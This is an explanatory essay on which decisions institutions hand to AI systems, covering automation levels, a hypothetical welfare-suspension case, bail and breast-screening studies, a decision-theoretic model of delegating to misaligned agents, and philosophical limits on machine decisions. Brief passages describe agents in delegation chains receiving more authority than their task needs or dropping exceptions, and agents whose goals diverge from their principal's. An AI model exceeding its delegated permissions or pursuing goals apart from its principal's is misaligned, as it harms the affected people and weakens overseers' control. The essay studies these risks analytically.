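# Which decisions AI systems should make, and what "responsible AI" means

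## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that normally takes human judgement, such as reading documents, spotting patterns or estimating what is likely to happen. Banks use them to assess loan applications, employers to sort job applicants, and public bodies to look for fraud. In each case, somebody has to decide how much the system may do. It can supply a fact to a person who then decides, decide and act with nobody watching, or do one of many things in between. Much of the debate over this choice now takes place under the label "responsible AI", a disputed term for AI that people make and use properly.

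Handing over a decision, or delegating it, means giving another agent, human or machine, the power to choose on one's behalf. Everyday usage is looser. *AI decision-making*, an introductory page from the ethics institute Carnegie Council, defines the phrase as processes in which AI systems give guidance or input to help humans choose, so strictly speaking the machine decides nothing. *The question AI can't answer for us* (2026), from the Australian non-profit The Ethics Centre, describes systems as "already making decisions about who gets a loan". Both organisations have credit in mind and could well be describing the same software.

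### Ability and authority

When an institution considers delegating a decision to an AI system, it has to ask whether the system can make the decision well and whether it should have the authority to make it. The institution can largely answer the first question by running the system on past cases where the right answer later became clear and comparing its error count with that of the staff who do the job now. The second question concerns decision authority, the recognised power to settle a matter for others, and the institution cannot answer it from error counts alone.

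In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the philosopher David Estlund named the mistake of inferring that people should rule from the claim that they know best. The essay was part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether economists and graduates should have more say in politics. Estlund granted for the sake of argument that they know best and replied: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Some further premise has to connect knowing with ruling. A premise that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws would be too broad, because whether Catholics had a right to rule would then depend only on whether Catholicism was true. Estlund proposed that expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, including people who are mistaken about the matter at hand. He was writing about voters, but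 the argument that a machine should decide because it knows best lacks a connecting premise too.

Philosophers similarly distinguish theoretical from practical authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, a theoretical authority is an expert whose advice gives people reasons to believe something but leaves them free to ignore it. A practical authority can impose duties, and so gives people reasons to act. A program that estimates how much tax a person owes acts as an expert. The same program's estimate has the force of an order once the tax office lets it go out as a bill without anyone reviewing it.

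The two questions are related, and philosophers disagree about how far ability counts towards authority. *Political Legitimacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) sets out the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that one party normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first party's directives than by relying on their own judgement. Someone who agrees with Raz will therefore give a system's track record great weight, while someone who agrees with Estlund will still want to know who accepted that record as a reason to obey the system.

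### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers worked on the division of labour between people and computers long before modern AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, where an operator uses sensors and mechanical arms to search for objects and recover them. Their report is the origin of a ten-step scale for the level of automation: how far a system goes, from offering information to acting without asking anyone. In the short form in which most people now meet it, the scale starts with a computer that gives no help and ends with one that decides everything and ignores the human. The middle steps matter most in practice:

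- At level 5 the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead.
- At level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is important because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is away from the desk, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system acts.

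A single number for the level of automation leaves out a lot, because designers can automate one part of a decision heavily and leave another alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the process into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. For example, a car's navigation system collects traffic reports and works out routes without human help, proposes one route at the choice stage, and leaves the driving to the driver.

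Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding which functions designers should automate, and how far. They meant "should" in an engineering sense, judging automation by how well the person and the machine perform together. Because automation changes what the remaining people do, designers first consider its effects on them, such as workload, awareness of the situation and loss of skill. They then consider the system's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. The model describes precisely what an institution might delegate, but doesn't address whether the institution has the right to delegate it.

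### An invented case: the suspended payment

Suppose a welfare agency pays Marta, who has two children, a monthly benefit that shrinks as her earnings rise. An employer's tax filing lists her March wages as far higher than the amount she declared. She may have hidden income, or the employer may have recorded two months' pay in one or entered another worker's wages under her number. The agency can keep paying, ask her for her pay slips, or stop the payment while it investigates. If it stops the payment wrongly, Marta cannot pay her rent, but if it wrongly keeps paying, it loses public money or later demands the money back from a household that has already spent it.

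The agency could run the same software in three ways.

| Stage | Flag version | Approval version | Automatic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software matches benefit records with tax records | Same | Same |
| Analysing it | Software scores each mismatch and ranks the files | Same | Same |
| Choosing | A caseworker reads the file and decides | Software proposes "stop"; a caseworker accepts or refuses | Software chooses "stop" whenever the score passes a fixed line |
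| Acting | The caseworker suspends the payment and writes to Marta | Software suspends the payment and sends the letter once the caseworker accepts | Software suspends the payment, sends the letter and then notifies staff |

At the stage of choice, the flag version is at level 1 of the old scale, the approval version at level 5 and the automatic version at level 7. The first two stages and the accuracy of the score are the same in all three versions, so testing the software on past files would give the same result for each. The agency therefore cannot decide which version to run from that test alone.

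People don't control the whole process in the flag version either, even though a caseworker makes every decision to stop a payment. If the matching produces 40,000 mismatches and the agency has staff to read 2,000 files, the ranking determines which files they read. Marta's caseworker is free to choose among the options in her case, but did not help select it for review.

### Responsibility, accountability, liability, legitimacy

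Suppose the employer made the error, the agency stopped the payment, and Marta lost her flat. People who then ask "who is responsible?" may mean any of four things.

Moral responsibility depends on who could have acted otherwise and fairly deserves blame. A responsibility gap occurs when an AI system causes harm for which no person can fairly be blamed.

In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi define accountability as one party's obligation to justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or an electorate, that can question it and pass judgement.

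Liability is the legal duty to pay or otherwise put things right.

Legitimacy concerns whether the agency had the right to decide the matter in this way, however accurate the decision was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this right from the power to make people comply. It reports that many philosophers also distinguish legitimacy from justice, holding that a legitimate institution can still reach an unjust result.

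In practice, some of the four often apply without the others. A minister can be accountable to parliament for Marta's case without having heard of it. The agency may be liable even if everyone in it took reasonable care. Novelli and colleagues mention strict liability, which does not require fault, as a case of being answerable without being morally responsible. An agency that promptly compensates every victim may still lack legitimacy, for instance if no law allowed it to suspend benefits based on a score. Novelli and colleagues add that AI poses a particular difficulty, because a wrong output may come from skewed data, a programming error, misuse or several of these together. When nobody can tell which, the effect resembles the old problem of "many hands", where so many people contributed to an outcome that no one can identify the person at fault.

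### When the system delegates in turn

The 1978 undersea scale assumes one person and one computer. Researchers have revised it for AI agents, which are programs that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out multi-step tasks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' in-house agents by risk, traces a five-level scale for agents back through the levels of driving automation and the four-stage model to the undersea scale.

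*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents that newest scale, which names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. To show that the level is a choice, the paper varies only the role and keeps the agent's model, its tools and the user's request (for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI) the same. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent contacts an approver only when it needs something like a password or a signature on a consequential action. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off-switch. Developers can therefore choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each step, or let a weak one run unsupervised all day on a narrow task.

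Feng and colleagues also point out that neighbouring levels can carry similar risks. An agent that needs only one simple approval from a user to reach a risky result is about as risky as one that needs no approval. In Marta's case, the approval version differs from the automatic version only to the extent that the caseworker actually checks before clicking.

Their definition of a "user" includes other AI systems, which makes the scale harder to apply, because the approver of an agent's work may be a second agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind stress that delegation must transfer authority and responsibility as well as divide up the task. A principal may even delegate the delegation itself, by asking an agent to find and instruct other agents.

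Suppose Marta's caseworker tells a coordinating agent to clear the March mismatches, except where the employer has since corrected its filing. The coordinating agent sends one agent to search the records, another to write assessments and a third to update the payment system. Each link in this chain has its own level of automation, and the caseworker sees only the top one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. Each hand-over may compress the task or lose part of it, so the exception for corrected filings can drop out. An agent may also receive more authority than its task requires, such as the power to change a file it was only told to summarise. The proposed remedy is to narrow permissions at every hand-over and keep a record of the chain, but the paper describes this as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet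 a settled consensus.

Long chains of delegation also make it harder to say who is to blame. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the contracts. If A delegates to B and B to C, then A claims against B for C's failure, and B seeks recourse from C. They concede that the person at the start cannot reasonably audit an agent many steps away, and they warn of an "accountability vacuum" in between. They therefore propose stopping points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or halt and ask the human for fresh authority. Taking on liability works only if some firm or public body will pay for the agent's failures, because software has no money of its own. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting people into a chain merely to absorb the blame. Marta's caseworker, who typed one sentence and never saw her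 file, would be an example.

### Where responsible AI comes in

Suppose the agency has promised the public to use only responsible AI. Whether the promise helps Marta depends on the definition of "responsible AI". If the definition lists qualities of the software, such as accuracy or freedom from bias, all three versions may satisfy it because they use the same software. If it requires a person to examine the facts before anyone loses income, it rules out the automatic version, and also the approval version if the caseworker approves without reading. The Ethics Centre's framework centres on the principle "ought before can", which means an organisation should ask whether a system should exist, and whether its purpose is legitimate, before asking whether it is feasible or profitable. The agency could honestly answer that finding wrong payments is a legitimate purpose and still not know whether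 it may stop Marta's money before a caseworker has opened her file.

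## The case for giving a decision to whoever makes it better

The welfare agency could settle its question about Marta by finding out which version of the software leads to the least harmful mistakes and running it. People who defend this answer start with the households affected. If a machine would err less often than a caseworker, then each month the agency leaves the caseworker in charge, some households lose money they would otherwise have kept.

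### Bias and noise

Defenders of this view say that human decisions are biased, meaning their errors lean in one direction, and noisy, meaning they vary for no good reason. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, economists who study criminal justice, describe a good deal of noise in American courts, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and a single judge treats similar cases differently from day to day.

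In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that algorithms can help government agencies make better decisions. Algorithms use statistical predictors instead of mental shortcuts, so they can counteract cognitive biases, and they give the same answer whenever they receive the same inputs. Sunstein's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) describes "current offense bias", in which judges deciding on bail put too much weight on the current charge. Doctors deciding whom to test for a heart attack similarly put too much weight on the patient's current symptoms. Sunstein said in an interview that if an algorithm reduces such errors when lives are at stake, the moral case for using it "starts to look really strong".

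*The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, argues from the affected person's point of view. It favors letting an algorithm decide a loved one's bail, provided nobody yet knows who the judge would be. That condition matters because the concern is inconsistency among judges, and a family that knew it had a careful judge might choose differently.

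Joseph Raz's account of authority comes closest to this view but differs on what counts as "better". Raz asks whether people act more in line with their own reasons when they follow an authority, whereas a welfare agency may call a decision "better" because it saves taxpayers money.

### Bail in New York

The best-known evidence concerns bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a machine-learning model, using several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The model estimated risk from the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, and did not use race. The main outcome, which the paper calls "crime" for short,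 was failure to appear in court, the risk that judges had to consider under New York law.

The data for this comparison are incomplete because researchers can see how released defendants behaved, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. If the model recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to check the recommendation against. The judge may also have jailed that person for a reason missing from the files, such as their behaviour in the courtroom, so researchers can't safely assume that jailed defendants resemble released ones with the same record.

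Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by relying on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The two groups of 100 should be alike. The researchers know how all 90 people released by the lenient judge behaved, so they can let the model pick the ten riskiest and count those ten as jailed, leaving 80 released. That matches the strict judge's number, and nobody has to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. If the model's 80 miss fewer court dates than the strict judge's 80, the model made better choices about whom to jail.

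The headline figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model decides every case from scratch. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or the number jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges, because the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

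Judges may also care about things the model doesn't predict. A judge who seems bad at forecasting missed court dates may instead be trying to prevent violence or avoid racial inequity. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. They also found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

Later research has mostly supported the claim that judges predict badly. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges were almost as likely to free someone with a 75% risk of crime as someone with a 48% risk. It also describes a model that was trained only to imitate judges' decisions but did better than the judges at reducing crime. Since the model had no better goal and no more information than the judges, its advantage most likely came from applying their usual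 habits without the day-to-day variation, as the argument from noise predicts. The review also cites an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

Some judges seem to know useful things that no file contains, but most do worse than an algorithm when they override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examined cases where judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. In those cases, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of them chose no better than at random. The remaining 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. A court that trusts every judge's discretion to get the benefit of those few will therefore get worse decisions from the rest.

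The evidence is mixed. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used a randomised trial of a risk score that courts show to judges before trial. It compared the judges' decisions on cash bail with those that the score alone or a large language model would have made. Both classified defendants less accurately than the judges did. *Man and machine* describes a comparison of this kind in which the score's recommendations had a higher rate of false positives, and so were harsher than necessary.

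These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different systems. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model from New York City case files, while the trial assessed a ready-made score and an early language model. Neither result necessarily applies to a different algorithm or court. Anyone who thinks the better decider should decide can accept both results and conclude that a court has to test the particular system it plans to use.

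### Breast screening in Sweden

The bail figures come from simulations on old records, but in Swedish breast screening, researchers let an AI system take over part of a real decision and followed the patients for two years. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to either this standard double reading or screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

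The AI therefore decided which scans got a second reader, though a radiologist still judged every scan. This transferred a modest amount of authority to the AI. If a woman's scan scored 9, one radiologist read it instead of two.

Sánchez (2026) reports the earlier results for the full group in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical diagnosis. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do. Even with higher detection overall, the AI could have sent some dangerous cancers to a single reader who missed them. Those would surface later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds.

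The final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published in *The Lancet*, address this worry:

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

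Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the first row as 12% fewer interval cancers. The counts were 82 and 93, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, the margin the researchers had set in advance. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant.

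This trial is better evidence for the accuracy argument than the bail study, because the researchers assigned women to AI-supported screening at random and then tracked their outcomes. But it covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography device, with fairly experienced radiologists, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Sánchez points out that it did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Jessie Gommers, the trial's first author, said the results do not support replacing health professionals, since every scan still needed at least one radiologist.

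*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial with 31,301 women in which AI cleared low-risk scans without any radiologist. Researchers compared this strategy with standard double reading on the same women. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also called back 14.8% more women for further tests, so it did not meet the trial's standard for that outcome. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

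In the Spanish study, the AI strategy found one more cancer per 1,000 women but also frightened more healthy women by recalling them. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether that makes it the better decider, because the answer depends on how bad a needless recall is compared with a missed cancer.

### When delegation pays

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea of handing a decision to a better decider. A principal, the person or body whose decision it is, chooses whether to decide alone or let an agent decide. The principal is unsure of the agent's *accuracy* (how well its beliefs fit the facts), *value alignment* (how closely its goals match the principal's) and *reach* (the range of problems and options open to it), and has to weigh the three against each other.

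In the simplest case, the principal and agent want the same things and face the same problems, and differ only in their beliefs. Suppose the world is in one of two states, *a* or *b*, and the principal gives each a probability of .5. She has to choose between two bets. Bet 1 pays 1 in state *a* and loses 1 in state *b*, and Bet 2 does the reverse. Each has an expected payoff of .5 × 1 − .5 × 1 = 0, so she expects to gain nothing by deciding alone.

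The agent has better evidence. If the true state is *a*, it gives *a* a probability of .8 and *b* .2. If the true state is *b*, it gives *a* a probability of .1 and *b* .9.

| True state | Agent's expected payoff from Bet 1 | Agent's expected payoff from Bet 2 | Agent chooses | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | .8 − .2 = .6 | −.6 | Bet 1 | 1 |
| *b* | .1 − .9 = −.8 | .8 | Bet 2 | 1 |

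Delegating is worth 1 to the principal and deciding alone is worth 0, even though the agent is never certain. The agent only has to favor the right choice in each state, and the principal doesn't need to know in advance which choice it will favor.

That covers one decision. To be willing to hand over every possible decision, the principal needs what the theory calls total trust:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

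E(X) is the value the agent expects X to have, and E_π is the principal's expectation. The condition requires that whenever she learns that the agent expects something to be worth at least t, she comes to expect at least t as well. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that she meets this condition if and only if she is willing to delegate every problem to the agent. If she totally trusts the agent, she never expects to do better by deciding for herself. Otherwise, there is some decision she should keep.

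A decision of that kind can arise when the agent is overconfident. Suppose the agent says it is 99% sure of something, and the principal, knowing that it tends to be overconfident, is only 80% sure after hearing this. They are offered a bet that costs .90 and pays back 1 if the agent is right. The agent expects to gain .09 and accepts, but she expects to lose .10 and would refuse. Even if the agent is far better informed than she is on almost every subject, overconfidence in one area is enough to rule out total trust. Herrmann and colleagues say that this condition rarely holds in practice.

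### Misaligned agents and narrow tasks

Unlimited delegation is even harder to justify when the agent may have different goals from the principal. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the principal should then delegate every decision only if, once she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would agree with its preferences between any two acts. If they would rank some pair of acts differently, she could one day face a choice between just those two, and an agent entrusted with every decision would pick the wrong one.

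A narrow task can leave such choices out. In the paper's example, the principal will have to take or refuse a bet on rain, at a price she doesn't know yet. She thinks the probability of rain is .5. The agent will report either .6 or .4, and she believes it is so cautious that .6 means rain is certain and .4 means there will certainly be no rain. If the bet returns 1 and its price is .90, an agent that reports .6 would refuse it, although she would want to accept if she knew what the agent believed. She should still delegate, because she would also have refused at that price without the agent's information, and at prices between .40 and .60 the agent accepts when it will rain and refuses when it won't.

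That example involves different beliefs and shared goals. Another one shows what different goals cost. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get 0. If she always opens it, she can expect 2. Bob may decide for her, and he first gets to rule out one of the values that the box doesn't hold. If Bob wanted what Alice wants, delegating to him would raise her expected payoff to about 2.33. But Bob's own payoff is either 4 higher than hers or 3 lower, with equal chance, so sometimes he is too keen to open the box and sometimes too reluctant. Averaged over the twelve equally likely cases, Alice can expect about 1.92. Bob knows more than she does, and she should still decide for herself. (The paper's own tally leaves out two of Bob's winning cases, which makes him look worse than he is, but it reaches the same verdict.)

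Bob would be worth using with a little less bias or a little more information. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people routinely accept such trade-offs when they use a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay, or a doctor who spends less time on their case than they would like.

Reach complicates the calculation because a capable agent may face different problems from the principal's, as well as giving better answers to the same ones. In the paper's example, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to those three and two more. They have identical beliefs and goals and follow the same rule. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice's expected payoff is about 0.67 and Bob's is 1.9, because his two extra boxes are valuable. Alice would gain by delegating even if Bob charged a moderate fee. Greater reach can also make delegation worse. If an automated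 negotiator gets into high-stakes deals that its owner would never have entered, the owner may lose by delegating to it even if it handles each deal better than the owner could.

So the principal has to compare how well she would do on the problems she would face with how well the agent would do on the problems *it* would face. Testing both on the same cases leaves out half of that comparison.

The theory assumes that both parties have coherent probabilities and always maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues concede that AI systems built on neural networks often don't behave this way. They reply that if unlimited delegation needs near-perfect alignment even between ideal reasoners, it can only be harder with opaque ones. That seems right for their negative result. Their positive result, that limited delegation to a misaligned agent can benefit the principal, is more vulnerable to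 the objection. It depends on the principal having a fair idea of how the agent will behave in the cases that come up, which is hard to know if the agent's goals shift with context. The principal can learn this by trial and error when stakes are low, but Herrmann and colleagues accept that this helps less as the stakes rise.

### Who sets the payoffs

All of this depends on payoffs, which somebody has to choose. The theory uses the principal's payoffs. In Marta's case the principal is the agency, so a system perfectly aligned with the agency's goals could still conflict badly with hers.

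The choice can determine whether someone loses a payment, even when the software's accuracy stays the same. Suppose the software makes a well-founded estimate that there is a 70% chance Marta hid income. If the agency thinks that wrongly stopping a payment is as bad as wrongly making one, it should stop payments when the chance of hidden income is above 50%, and Marta loses her money. If it thinks that a wrongful stop is nine times as bad, because families may lose their homes, it should stop payments only when the chance is above 90%, and Marta keeps her money.

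Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* that questions about algorithmic bias should start from a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes by how good they are for society as a whole. The policymaker first states what counts and how much, then asks what the algorithm should do. An algorithm also gives critics a fixed rule to challenge. A caseworker makes the same trade-off between wrongly stopping payments and wrongly making them, but usually without stating how much weight each error gets, and perhaps with different weights on different days.

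This is a good answer to the charge that algorithms bring in values that human decisions lack. It doesn't settle who may choose the social welfare function. No accuracy test can settle that either, because someone has to set the payoffs before the test can be scored.

### What nobody measured

A system can also look better than it is because the records leave something out. The bail researchers had no outcomes for jailed defendants. Similarly, a welfare agency learns whether someone hid income only when it investigates, and it investigates the people it already suspects. A model trained on those files may learn whom the agency used to suspect. Sunstein grants that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination when their inputs or the outcomes they predict reflect it. In *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, a critique of Sunstein, Mills (2023) accepts most of the theoretical argument but argues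 that people will misuse algorithms unless they attend to empirical and technical problems.

Some harms never appear in the agency's files. If Marta borrows from a moneylender to pay the rent, the database shows only that her payment was suspended and then corrected a few weeks later.

Supporters of this view can reply that the agency should fix poor measurement by measuring better. It could investigate a random sample of mismatches, including ones that look innocent, and ask the families afterwards how the suspension affected them. Supporters can add that critics should hold caseworkers to the same standard, since nobody measured the harm from caseworkers' decisions either. The bail studies give this reply some support, because most judges who relied on information that wasn't in the files made worse decisions as a result.

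The reply is weaker on the problem of uniform errors. Getting rid of noise makes errors more uniform, and uniform errors can do more damage before anyone catches them. A careless caseworker makes mistakes only in their own files, and a colleague may notice, whereas a program that misreads two months' pay as one makes the same mistake about every worker whose employer files that way, all in the same week. An agency that counts only the average number of mistakes per file will not detect this difference.

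### The verdict on Marta's payment

On this view, the agency should choose among its three versions by comparing their results rather than on principle. It should take a random sample of March mismatches, find out the truth about each, and work out what the flag, approval and automatic versions would have done. The software's score is the same in all three, but the final decisions differ, so the agency should also measure how often caseworkers correct the score. It then has to weigh the harm from each kind of error, counting lost homes as well as lost money.

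The comparison also has to include how many files each option covers. Caseworkers can read 2,000 of the 40,000 mismatches. If they wrongly stop 5% of the payments they review, they harm 100 households. The automatic version gets through all 40,000, so even if it wrongly stops only 1%, it harms 400. It also finds far more real overpayments. Whether that benefit outweighs the additional harm depends on how much weight each is given.

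A sensible agency would probably split the decision. Software could keep payments going by itself when the tax filing shows an obvious employer error, since a mistake there costs one month's overpayment. It could stop payments by itself only where testing had shown that it was almost never wrong. Marta's file, at 70%, belongs in neither group, and the easiest way to improve that decision is to ask her for her pay slips. Success with March mismatches would not justify letting the same software assess disability claims, because the case for delegation holds only for the kind of problem the agency tested.

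But if the tests are good, the agency's estimates of harm include what families suffer, and the automatic version still does better in cases like Marta's, then the agency should use it. Marta may want a person to read her file before her money stops, but on this view her wish counts only to the extent that granting it would lead to a better decision or spare her distress that the agency can quantify.

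## The case for keeping some decisions human

Marta may want a person to read her file for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Some philosophers and lawyers would agree with her, because they think certain decisions belong with people even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. The more familiar argument is that people should stay involved because they catch errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call that argument plausible today but expect it to "wear thin" as technology improves. Anyone who wants a lasting limit on machine decisions therefore has to find something wrong with them besides their error rate. That person also has to say which decisions the limit covers, whether machines may still give advice, and whether the limit would hold if a machine could give good reasons.

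### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote one of the first chatbots, ELIZA, in 1966. One version imitated a psychiatrist by answering people with follow-up questions. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), colleagues who should have known better asked for privacy so they could tell it their secrets, and psychiatrists suggested using such programs with patients. Weizenbaum became a critic of his own field. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

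1. Some tasks, such as judging a defendant or treating a psychiatric patient, demand judgement and wisdom.
2. A computer can only calculate, which means applying logic to whatever it has been given.
3. People should therefore not give computers these tasks, even when a computer would reach the correct answer.

Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding, which a programmer can reduce to computation, from choosing, which involves things like emotion, according to Just Tech's summary of the book. Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and might get some right. He objected that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). He thought people know some things only because they have bodies, and others only because other people have treated them as human beings.

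He was happy to let an autopilot fly a plane. But he questioned a system that would interview psychiatric patients and write up their profiles, even though a doctor could still choose the treatment. His limit therefore rules out some advice from computers, as well as some decisions.

Weizenbaum was less clear about whether a better machine would change his mind. In one passage he wrote that people should not *now* give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise. That objection would no longer apply if somebody found out how. Elsewhere he reserved some acts of thought for humans "however intelligent machines may be made to be". A defence of this stronger claim must explain why a sound judgement from an alien intelligence is worse than the same judgement from a person.

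### Moor's reply

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor rejected Weizenbaum's argument, accusing him of confusing a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a community may treat its members better than anyone who belongs to it, and a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it never catches one.

Moor treated competence as something to test. If the task is picking winning horses, people can count the winners. If the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays, they can examine the justifications. He pointed to MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics using more than 200 rules and could explain how it reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable. He thought a computer might conceivably one day defend a court ruling with detailed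 precedents and a superb theory of justice.

Competence alone did not satisfy him, because people also have to ask whether using the computer serves their values. He considered three tempting rules and rejected them all:

- **Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.** A much better medical program might save enough lives to outweigh that wish.
- **Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently.** It could be worth losing some competence to spare people dangerous or very boring work.
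- **Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.** If computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took over, there would be a strong case for removing the override.

Moor's one limit was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or which of them come first, because we would have no further standard for checking the answer. He thought this left a wide range of decisions open to computers, because people rarely change their basic goals.

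Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that this limit is impossible to keep because values are intertwined with computer decision making. For example, a bank may build a credit program to avoid risky borrowers and accept that it will turn away some people who would have repaid, as Susienka notes in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a 2026 article in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. The bank has then already judged lending to someone who defaults to be a worse error than refusing someone who would have repaid.

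Moor's limit likewise requires a person at the welfare agency to decide how much worse it is to stop a payment wrongly than to make one wrongly. If the software instead learns its cut-off from caseworkers' past decisions, it will adopt whatever weighting of the two errors they happened to use, and people may not notice that the agency never chose one itself.

### Describing and evaluating

The philosopher Scott Robbins distinguishes descriptive outputs, which report how things are, from evaluative outputs, which say how something ought to be judged. In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), he argues that people should not delegate evaluation to machines, for four reasons. Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, and machines lack the moral agency that evaluating requires. A machine that evaluated could also change people's values. Finally, we judge an evaluation by the considerations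 behind it, which contemporary AI cannot supply.

*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), also by Robbins, illustrates his point about measurement. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can check the result with a biopsy. There is no comparable test for whether software was right to call a job applicant a "good candidate". Even if the applicant does well in the job, another applicant might have done better, and reasonable committees disagree about what makes a candidate good.

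This limit concerns the software's output, so it applies to advice as much as to action. It would bar software from rating a job candidate as good, even if a hiring committee made the final decision. It would not by itself prevent software from acting alone on a plain fact, such as by blocking a bank card that its owner has reported stolen.

One objection is that almost every classification contains an evaluation. Suppose the agency's software labels Marta's file "suspicious". The word describes her records, but it also implies that somebody ought to investigate her. A more factual-sounding label, such as "tax filing shows wages 80% above the declared amount", also involves evaluation, because somebody chose to compare wages and to display a gap of 80% but not one of 20%. Those choices depend on a view about which households deserve scrutiny. If that much evaluation disqualifies an output,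 almost all machine outputs are disqualified.

Robbins partly answers this in the abstract of an earlier talk, *What Machines Shouldn't Do* (2023), where he warns that people could lose control over which facts justify an evaluative term. On that reading, the agency's staff may decide that a gap above 50% counts as suspicious, defend that rule in public and let software find the files that meet it, because people still made the evaluation. But if the software learned the label from old files and nobody can state the criteria for it, people didn't make the evaluation. The proposal therefore works better as a rule about who sets the standard than about which words may appear on the screen.

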